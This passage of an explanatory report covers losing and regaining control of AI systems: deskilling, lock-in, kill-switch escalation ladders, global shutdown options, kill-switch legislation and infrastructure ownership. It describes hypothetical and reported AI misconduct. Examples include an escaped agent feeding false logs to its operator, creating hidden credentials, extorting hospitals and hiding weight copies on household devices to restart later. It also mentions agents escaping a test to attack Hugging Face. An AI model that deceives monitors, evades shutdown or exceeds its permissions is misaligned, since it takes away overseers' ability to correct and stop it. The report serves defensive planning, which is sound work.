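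Suppose the agency can keep a small trained team for $500,000 a year, or $2 million over the four years after the first. If the system proves harmful, the agency can stop it for another $2 million instead of accepting $10 million in harm, which saves $8 million before counting the cost of the team. The money spent on the team is wasted if the system is harmless. Keeping the team is therefore worthwhile if the chance of serious harm is greater than one in four.

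Two things could make the real decision harder. The agency would have to pay to stop using the system, but the people harmed are those whose claims it wrongly rejects, so the agency may not stop even in the first year. The cost of stopping also depends on other employers. An agency can hire experienced staff from another, but not if all of them have stopped training people, so stopping becomes more expensive as more employers adopt such systems, much as in Arthur's lock-in model.

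### Evidence that people lose skills

In this example, the growing difficulty of taking decisions back from AI depends partly on people losing skills they no longer use. The most discussed evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen.

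*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

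Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team allowed for patients' age and sex.

The study was not a controlled experiment, and conditions changed while it ran. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study also lacks data on how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The results with AI suggest that lost skill may not be the whole explanation. Even with the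 tool, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the tool's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors missed more of them.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 13 doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI.

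| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI use. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. If so, dependence on AI might be reversible. But AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

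Evidence from the rest of medicine is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Doctors in that study maintained their unaided detection rates, but the experience they gained over three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

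In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their skill at reading the instruments and handling the controls, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If other professions are similar, people who stop making decisions may still be able to carry out each task but find it harder to judge which one is needed.

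These studies test people who learned to work without automation, so they can't show what happens to people who start their careers with AI and never learn the older methods. Practice can restore a skill that someone once had, but teaching it from scratch takes longer and requires teachers who still have it.

### Running for 72 hours without AI

Many organisations say staff could take over if their AI systems failed, but few have checked. One proposal is to test whether an institution could run safely for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff.

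The proposal uses chemical plants as its main example. In 2022 an AI system controlled a distillation column at a plant owned by the Japanese company JSR for 35 days. Such plants have separate safety devices that shut equipment down if the pressure or temperature gets too high, and these do not depend on AI. The test would show whether staff can also keep the plant running. It would work roughly like this:

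1. Managers decide in advance when staff must switch the AI off or treat its output only as advice. Examples are faulty sensor data, settings that swing back and forth, signs of hacking and an operator's sense that something is wrong.
2. Any operator at the controls can switch it off without asking a manager.
3. Staff run the equipment themselves for up to 72 hours. They record their errors and how long it takes to bring the plant to a stable state, with a target such as 30 minutes.
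4. Engineers find the fault. The AI then gives only advice for a time, while staff make the decisions and compare the two.

In an imagined exercise accompanying the proposal, staff expect to stabilise the column within half an hour but take much longer. One junior operator realises that he has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides. Nobody has published results from such a test at a real plant, so it is unclear how many plants would pass.

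Failing a three-day test of working without AI would reveal a serious problem, but passing would not show that an institution could cope with a longer or more widespread failure. Staff can work extra shifts and postpone maintenance and planning for three days, but not for a year. The institution's suppliers would also still be using AI during the test, whereas a widespread failure might affect them all at once. Hospitals would have to begin with simulations, because a real test could harm patients.

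The test measures whether staff can take over, but an institution can pass it and still fail to serve the public, which is the concern in gradual disempowerment. However, an employer who has to keep enough trained staff to pass still needs them, so those staff keep some of their leverage.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

People have often outlasted bad institutions because rulers die, empires lose wars and later generations change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could remove these opportunities for recovery. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They use "lock-in" to mean this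 long-term stability, not the market lock-in that Arthur described.

Their argument has three parts. An institution must preserve its goals, act on them competently and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Computers can preserve information very accurately by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With 11 copies, it is less than one in two billion. But a written goal can still be ambiguous in situations its writers did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could preserve entire AI minds that understood the goal and consult them when new questions arose.

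To act on the goals, the institution would use AI systems that reliably pursue them, in place of officials with their own ambitions. They could also help it prevent the kinds of disruption that have ended institutions in the past:

| What has changed institutions | How advanced AI could prevent it | What could still cause change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers intervene | The institution becomes stronger than every rival, or all the major powers join it | A rival keeps enough strength to resist |
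| Leaders age and die | AI systems with the same goals can run indefinitely | The systems misunderstood the goals from the start |
| New technologies or social changes favour other values | The institution controls research and anticipates new ideas | Someone makes a discovery that it did not foresee |
| Members rebel | AI systems replace soldiers and officials | The systems turn out not to be loyal, or someone alters them |

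Copying protects against random errors but not against a flaw that every copy shares. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the institution would also need a yearly chance of failure of no more than about 0.7 in a million. No human organisation has come close to this reliability, though none has had workers that do not age and can be restored from a backup.

Competition may be the most important source of change, since an institution with powerful rivals has to adapt or lose to them. Extreme stability therefore probably requires one dominant power or an agreement among all the major ones. It also requires developers to solve the alignment problem well enough that AI systems keep pursuing the same goals. Solving it would help prevent rogue AI but would also make it easier for a government to stay in power permanently.

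Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability is possible, without claiming that it would be good. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone planning it, this kind of lock-in would usually require someone to choose the goals and build the institution around them. The founders could also choose to protect people's ability to change course, for instance by having AI systems refuse to help any government cancel an election. Later generations could then correct the founders' mistakes.

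## Shutting down an AI system that has escaped its operator

AI systems that refuse to help cancel an election protect later generations only while they work as their founders intended. If they stop working that way, people need to be able to switch them off. A *kill switch* is any means prepared in advance for stopping an AI system in an emergency, such as a power cable, a command that revokes the system's passwords or a law that lets a minister order a shutdown.

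How hard it is to shut down a system depends mostly on where it runs and who controls the machines. If the machines are in a known place and their owner cooperates, staff can cut off the power or the network. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, who calls a local switch "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". He thinks such measures could be enough for incidents like those of 2026, but describes a global shutdown as almost impossible. Between these extremes are cases where the machines are in one place but nobody with authority over them is willing or able to act.

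### The six-step ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines how the United States could respond to an AI system that has escaped its operator. It puts the possible responses in order, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system and detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
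| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has passwords and accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building's computers | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has itself been compromised, and a court order takes time |
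| 5. Force others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | One missed connection is enough to keep the system online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Officials would consider the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. Those steps could fail if the developer could not act, or refused to for commercial or legal reasons. They could also fail if the system used the developer's monitoring and passwords against the developer, or if the people responsible did not agree in time that they had lost control.

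If these four failures were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, all four would occur in one case in 10,000. Colgan and colleagues point out that they are not independent, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving or persuading the people in charge. The chance of all four could therefore be far higher.

### A system on leased hardware

The white paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might simply ignore legal obstacles. In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It begins to extract payments from them, presented as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

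Monitoring fails because the agent sends the firm false logs. Revoking the agent's credentials fails because it has created others through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list. The developer cannot shut the agent down either. Its licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the retrained agent or the machines it runs on.

The data centre's operator could still switch off the machines. But the machines serve a paying customer whose own records show nothing wrong, so the operator might reasonably wait for a court order. Disconnecting the building from the internet or the grid would also affect customers who have nothing to do with the agent.

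None of this makes a shutdown technically difficult. As Vermeer says, a technician could walk up to the right rack and unplug it. The firm could ask for this as soon as it believed the warnings. The delay comes from having to convince or compel someone with the authority to order it.

### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

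Officials would first have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. If officials then cut the building's grid power, it might keep running, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Large data centres commonly store enough diesel for a day or two and can order more.

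The law is also unclear, because Congress wrote the existing emergency powers for other purposes. The Federal Power Act, which is meant to keep electricity flowing, lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver it in an emergency. A 1934 law lets the president close wire communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, and no president has used it on the internet.

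If officials take 12 hours to find the data centre and 24 to get an order to cut its power, and its backup generators then run for 48 hours, the AI system stops after three and a half days. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, it could send 500 gigabytes of model weights elsewhere in just over an hour. It would still need suitable machines to run on, which may be hard to get. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

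### Three ways to stop a system that has spread worldwide

President Trump has suggested that people will "always have something to stop" AI systems, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026). *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three options for a worst case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The United States might be able to carry out these options alone and at short notice.

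**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead detonated high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, which would lower the voltage to about 50 volts. Many large computing facilities may offer similar protection.

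The pulse from each detonation would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spread out over time, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover between pulses.

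The option would work only under four conditions:

- The pulses do enough damage to the equipment that the AI depends on. Nobody can confirm this without setting one off.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and can deliver them to the right places.
- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back. People would lose power and communications, while the AI might have backups or shielded robots.
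- Other nuclear powers do not retaliate, although the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut off the power instead.

**Shutting down the internet** would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which could be combined.

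| Method | What the United States would need | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other | Control of nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of them probably foreign | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers | Use the numerical addresses directly |
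| Physically disconnect exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and near-unanimous international agreement | Use satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Disabling the naming system may be the most practical of these, since nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But many networks keep local copies of the address records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Physically disconnecting only the largest 10 to 20 of the more than 1,500 exchanges, along with some important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic.

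All three methods would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet, while payments, traffic control and industrial systems were failing.

One option is to build another AI to fight the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. It would have to break into systems and adapt as quickly as its opponent. Ideally it would contain its own kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

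A "hunter/killer" AI would instead delete the rogue system wherever it found it. It would need to be powerful enough to win while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. Its advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He considers AI tools more promising, but still speculative and dangerous. He therefore puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning a joint response before one begins.

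These conclusions depend partly on the scope of his study. He considered only measures that one country could take alone and at short notice, which excluded coordinated local shutdowns, though he thinks those could work better. The paper is strong evidence that the United States has no global kill switch, but it does not test what many governments could do together with a plan already in place. RAND has also run exercises on this kind of crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants played senior US security officials who had to advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

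### Matching the response to the cause

In his framework for such plans, Gruetzemacher distinguishes between *accidental* loss of control, which arises from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and *adversarial* loss, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it.

For accidental incidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halted trading in the flash crash. They suit failures that end once the systems involved are disconnected, and they allow a quick restart. If the breaker fails, the systems should disconnect by default.

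For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalating in steps, with more senior officials authorising each more severe measure. Measures stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. The mildest class of measures affects at most a single data centre. The next restricts networks and computing across a region or country, and the last shuts down power and production. Officials should move up a class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause.

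The framework requires defenders to recognise which kind of incident is under way, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, may be hard to classify, because they broke in deliberately but mainly to find out how a test was scored. Treating a hostile system's actions as an accident could be dangerous, because a quick restart would return the system to operation with information about how the defenders had responded.

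Circuit breakers also work poorly for some accidents. Gruetzemacher counts gradual dependence on AI as an accident, but a society that comes to rely on AI over 20 years may never cross a limit that would trigger a circuit breaker.

In an adversarial incident, people might lift restrictions too early because the system appears to have stopped running. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among thousands of household devices before it is contained. A small program then monitors the news for signs that the emergency is ending, and restarts the AI when it finds them. Restarting computers in a restricted diagnostic mode would give defenders time to search for hidden copies. Replacing the computers and network equipment would be safer, but much more expensive.

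### Whether preparation can make an impossible recovery possible

Gruetzemacher's most ambitious claim is that preparation can make recovery possible, though extremely costly, where it would otherwise be impossible. Engineers would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not overcome. For example, autonomous robots could contain hardware that stops them unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from human-controlled equipment. Intelligence is little help in guessing a random 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

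The claim is convincing when a single missing safeguard would make recovery impossible. If people could not stop a fleet of hostile robots because nobody had built in a way to do it, adding one before the crisis would change the outcome.

The argument is weaker as a general claim, since defenders have to identify all the important ways in which an AI could make its position permanent. Suppose there are 20, and engineers have a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. If the successes are independent, the chance of blocking all 20 is only about 36 per cent. Partial protection would still help, because an AI would have to find those left open and might need several of them. But it would not justify saying that recovery was possible.

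Some routes are also hard to close with engineering. An AI might persuade an official to issue an authorisation that it could not forge, or operate in a country with weaker protections. Shutting it down would not reverse some harms, such as deaths from an engineered disease it had already released. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring the equipment needed to make such weapons, but accepts that this regulation is politically harder.

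He also says people can start working on resilience immediately, though he admits it is unclear which organisation could manage the whole effort. Individual measures may be as practical as he says, but the complete programme probably isn't.

There is still a good case for attempting parts of it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to a RAND paper on protecting infrastructure from a superintelligent attacker, points out that successful defences would also work against an obedient AI used by a hostile state, a criminal or a company trying to seize power.

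### Laws that would require a kill switch

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these if it found that a serious incident had occurred.

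The bill covers a system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have 15 days to report an incident. Incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

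A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The fine alone might not be enough to force compliance, since a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, but the government could also sue. The company would have to preserve the model's weights for investigators and keep them secure.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the question by stating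 that an escape from a test counts as an incident.

The bill would also do little in the leased-hardware example. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little to be covered, and the developer has no control over the retrained agent. The emergency power applies only to covered companies, so the department could not use it to order an ordinary data centre or electricity company to act. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. This bill does require covered companies to have a working method, but that method covers only the first three steps of the ladder. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it by the end of the year.

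British ministers have rejected a similar idea. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. On 11 September 2026 the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026). The government reasoned that blocking a model within Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available or others were developed elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026).

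Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who writes forecasts about AI, considers the British parliament's decision to reject an off switch for AI understandable. He says in Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* that one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and infrastructure operators cooperated.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a system that runs in other countries. It does not apply to a dangerous system in a British data centre, where the power to order a shutdown could save days. The government's reason therefore supports a narrower law more than no law at all.

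### Chips that stop without permission

Most kill switches require someone to find the system and send it a command. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each data-centre chip could instead stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

The message would need a digital signature that the chip could check, so that an AI could not forge it or replay an old one. The authorities could then stop every such chip by withholding the message, without knowing which building held the rogue system. Cutting the network or jamming the signal would not help the AI, because the chips would also stop if the message did not arrive.

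The design makes a false shutdown more likely. A signalling service that worked 99.99 per cent of the time would fail for about 53 minutes a year, and any failure longer than a minute would stop the chips. Hospitals and payment companies that relied on those chips would lose their AI systems. With a weekly signal, a short failure would do no harm, but a rogue system could run for up to a week after the authorities withdrew permission. Separate signals for different data centres would let the authorities stop one site at a time, provided they knew where the system was.

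Existing chips do not have this feature, so the authorities would have to find a way to modify them or wait for owners to replace them. Foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid chips that another government could turn off. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would give hackers a new target. An attacker could keep a rogue system running by stealing the signing key, or stop every other system by blocking the signal.

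### False alarms, misuse and reluctance

Even if a kill switch works, someone has to decide when to use it, possibly before the facts are clear. Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 billion and reliably prevent an incident that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 5 per cent. But if officials acted whenever the chance was just above that level, about 19 out of 20 shutdowns would be false alarms. After the first few false alarms, people would probably object to the next shutdown even if the policy was correct.

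Preparation can make earlier action easier to justify. If stores of food and medicine, backup systems and manual procedures reduced the cost of the shutdown to $10 billion, it would be worthwhile even if the threat were only 1 per cent likely. Gruetzemacher's framework treats this as a second kind of resilience, the ability of society to withstand its own emergency measures. Uncertainty about whether the switch works makes earlier action harder to justify. If the $50 billion shutdown succeeded only half the time, officials should wait until the threat was at least 10 per cent likely.

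The power to shut down AI systems could also be abused. A government could shut down the systems of a company that had criticised it, or threaten to cut off another country that depended on its AI companies. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would use this power, what they would shut down and when that would be justified.

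The AI Kill Switch Act addresses some of this by requiring the department to consult other officials and report each order to Congress. Companies could also appeal to a court, but an order would stay in force while the department reconsidered it. The department would have five days to answer a company's petition, and the petition would be considered denied if it didn't. Keeping the order in force is necessary in a real emergency, because a dangerous system could do a lot of harm during an appeal, but it would hurt an innocent company and its customers if the alarm were false.

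Companies may instead wait too long to shut a system down. Vermeer tells Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy, because a company that shuts its system down loses business to competitors. Eran Kahana, a legal researcher at Stanford, argues that companies therefore have to decide in advance how they will respond. OpenAI's staff chose to continue the hacking test after the first alert in June 2026. A rule requiring them to pause it until they had explained the alert would have removed that choice.

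## Public and corporate control of essential infrastructure

OpenAI could stop its hacking test because it ran the computers. But people who lose control of a system often depend on machines owned by someone else, whose help they need to recover. The Conficker defenders needed help from the registries that manage web addresses. Hugging Face could not use commercial AI models to analyse the attack on it because the models' safeguards blocked its requests. Whoever runs *infrastructure*, the shared systems on which other activity depends, can therefore decide whether others regain control. These systems include power, payments, communications, cloud computing and, increasingly, AI models. People disagree about whether governments or companies should run them.

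### Whether a technology decides who has to run it

Three years after *Autonomous Technology*, Winner asked in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) whether a technology can settle this question by itself. He described two ways a technology can be political.

The design of a technology can settle a dispute within a community. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. The machine favoured large growers over small ones and over farm workers, whether or not anyone had planned this.

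In the second, the technology requires or favours a particular form of authority. Friedrich Engels argued in the 1870s that cotton mills, railways and ships need someone whose orders the rest obey, under any economic system. Winner's clearest example is the atomic bomb, which no country can keep safely without a strict chain of command. He also describes a weaker version, in which a technology merely fits one form of authority more easily. Supporters of solar power, for instance, thought it suited local control because households and towns could run it themselves.

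A power grid needs an operator with the authority to order a station to start or to disconnect a town, but this does little to determine who must own the grid. In the United States, private companies, cities, customer-owned cooperatives and a federal agency all run electricity systems with much the same equipment. People can therefore accept a strict chain of command in the control room and still choose who appoints the person in charge.

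Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that philosophers have applied Winner's question too narrowly, to individual objects and their immediate effects. This criticism fits infrastructure well, because the owner of a cable or server gets power from how much else depends on it.

### The case for public control

Private companies own much of the infrastructure that provides essential services other than water in the United States (Beecher 2024, *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure*). Federal and state commissions regulate these companies to prevent them from abusing a monopoly. The legal reasoning for this regulation goes back at least to the 1870s, when nine firms ran Chicago's grain warehouses and agreed on their prices. Farmers had few other ways to get grain to eastern markets, so Illinois capped the charges. The Supreme Court upheld the cap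 in 1877 because the business affected the public interest.

The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman has revived this reasoning for modern services. Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, identifies infrastructure by three conditions:

- *Scale.* A large provider has such an advantage in cost or reach that smaller competitors struggle to survive.
- *Necessity.* People need the service in order to do many other things.
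- *Vulnerability.* The provider can exploit or exclude the people who depend on it.

Rahman proposes that regulators oversee the provider and that "firewalls" keep it out of businesses where it could favour itself over its own customers. The government could also offer a *public option*, a service of its own that people can use instead. He adds that regulators should answer more directly to the public.

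A public provider can also serve people whom companies would leave out. In the mid-1930s about one in ten American farms had electricity, because private utilities expected too little profit from rural lines. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, and lent money to farmers' cooperatives. Twenty years later more than nine in ten farms had electricity.

Regulating a private company is less drastic than replacing it, but it rewards the company for building, as in Unruh's account of carbon lock-in. The traditional formula for a utility's income shows how much:

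allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + r × B

Here B is the value of what the company has built, and r is the return that the regulator allows on it. If B is $2 billion and r is 8 per cent, the company can earn $160 million a year for its investors and lenders. A new $500 million power station would add $40 million a year. Helping customers insulate their homes might meet the same need for $100 million, but the company would earn nothing from it unless the regulator made an exception. Damage's *The Utility of Utilities* credits this model with explosive, if uneven, growth of the electricity system. *Public Utility and the Low-Carbon Future* accepts many criticisms of the model, but argues that a broader idea of public utility, held by American reformers in the early twentieth century, could help to cut emissions.

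*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies similar ideas to AI. It divides the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and finds that a few companies dominate several of them. A company that rents out computing power and also sells its own AI model has a reason to offer rival developers worse terms. Utility law could require it to treat rivals equally or to separate the two businesses. An earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that concentration can also threaten national security and resilience.

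Their argument is stronger for some layers than for others. Sitaraman returned to the subject in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. If newcomers can do this, models may not meet Rahman's condition of scale. Chips and cloud computing probably do meet it, and DeepSeek relied on chips from Nvidia.

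Utility law would also need to change before it suited AI, because a utility normally has to serve everyone who pays, and a safe AI company has to turn some customers away. Electricity companies face a milder version of this problem when a customer's wiring is dangerous, and they follow set rules on when to disconnect. An AI utility would need similar rules for cutting off an agent that was attacking other systems, and would have to apply them within minutes.

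Opponents of public control fear that the state will use infrastructure against its own citizens, who cannot appeal to any higher authority. Supporters reply that courts, elections and independent regulators can keep the government's political aims out of the daily running of a service. Sandeep Vaheesan's *Democracy in Power* argues for public control of the American grid. A hostile reviewer in *American Affairs* makes a different complaint, that Vaheesan's plan would appeal to people who like attending stakeholder meetings. That is a fair criticism of many public hearings, but people who never attend one can still vote out a government that lets the power fail.

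### The case for corporate control

Companies can hire specialists quickly and raise money without waiting for a vote on the budget. If a company has competitors, its customers can leave it much more easily than citizens can leave a country. A company can also refuse a government's orders. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and fought a court order requiring it until the FBI found another way in. But refusing can hurt the company. In 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

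A company that can refuse service to a government can also refuse it to anyone else, and its customers did not choose the person who decides. Defenders of corporate control argue that contracts and competition limit this power, but that is true only if customers have another supplier and enough time to switch. In two recent cases, customers had neither.

The American company SpaceX provides internet access through Starlink, a network of several thousand satellites. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a different satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, for help. Starlink was working in Ukraine within hours, and the first truckload of terminals arrived two days after the request, faster than most governments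 could have restored communications.

SpaceX then limited Ukraine's use of Starlink. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones, and Musk refused. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions barred service there without government approval. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian advance in the Kherson region in the autumn of 2022, and that troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

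In 2023 the US Defense Department signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract gave Ukraine more protection than relying on Elon Musk's goodwill, but it also made Ukraine more dependent on Washington. In early 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine could not easily switch providers because OneWeb, the closest European alternative, has about 650 satellites and far fewer available terminals than Starlink.

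Starlink also shows how an operator can help regain control. Russian troops had obtained terminals through intermediaries and were using them at the front and on drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals, which Ukraine could not have done alone, and many of those used by Russian troops stopped working.

The International Criminal Court used Microsoft's email and office software. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally prohibit American companies from providing services to the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

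Microsoft responded that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since the court kept its service while the official lost his. Microsoft did not say in that response who decided to disconnect him. The company later said that it had changed its policies, and that four judges whom the United States sanctioned in June had kept their accounts.

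Apple's case is weak evidence that companies protect their customers from governments. Apple could fight its order in court because the law on unlocking phones was unclear, whereas sanctions law is much clearer and carries heavy penalties. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but nobody has tested that promise. By October the International Criminal Court was preparing to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source package developed by a German state-owned company. The court could plan that move over several months, unlike a customer who loses an account overnight.

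### India's payment system and government internet shutdowns

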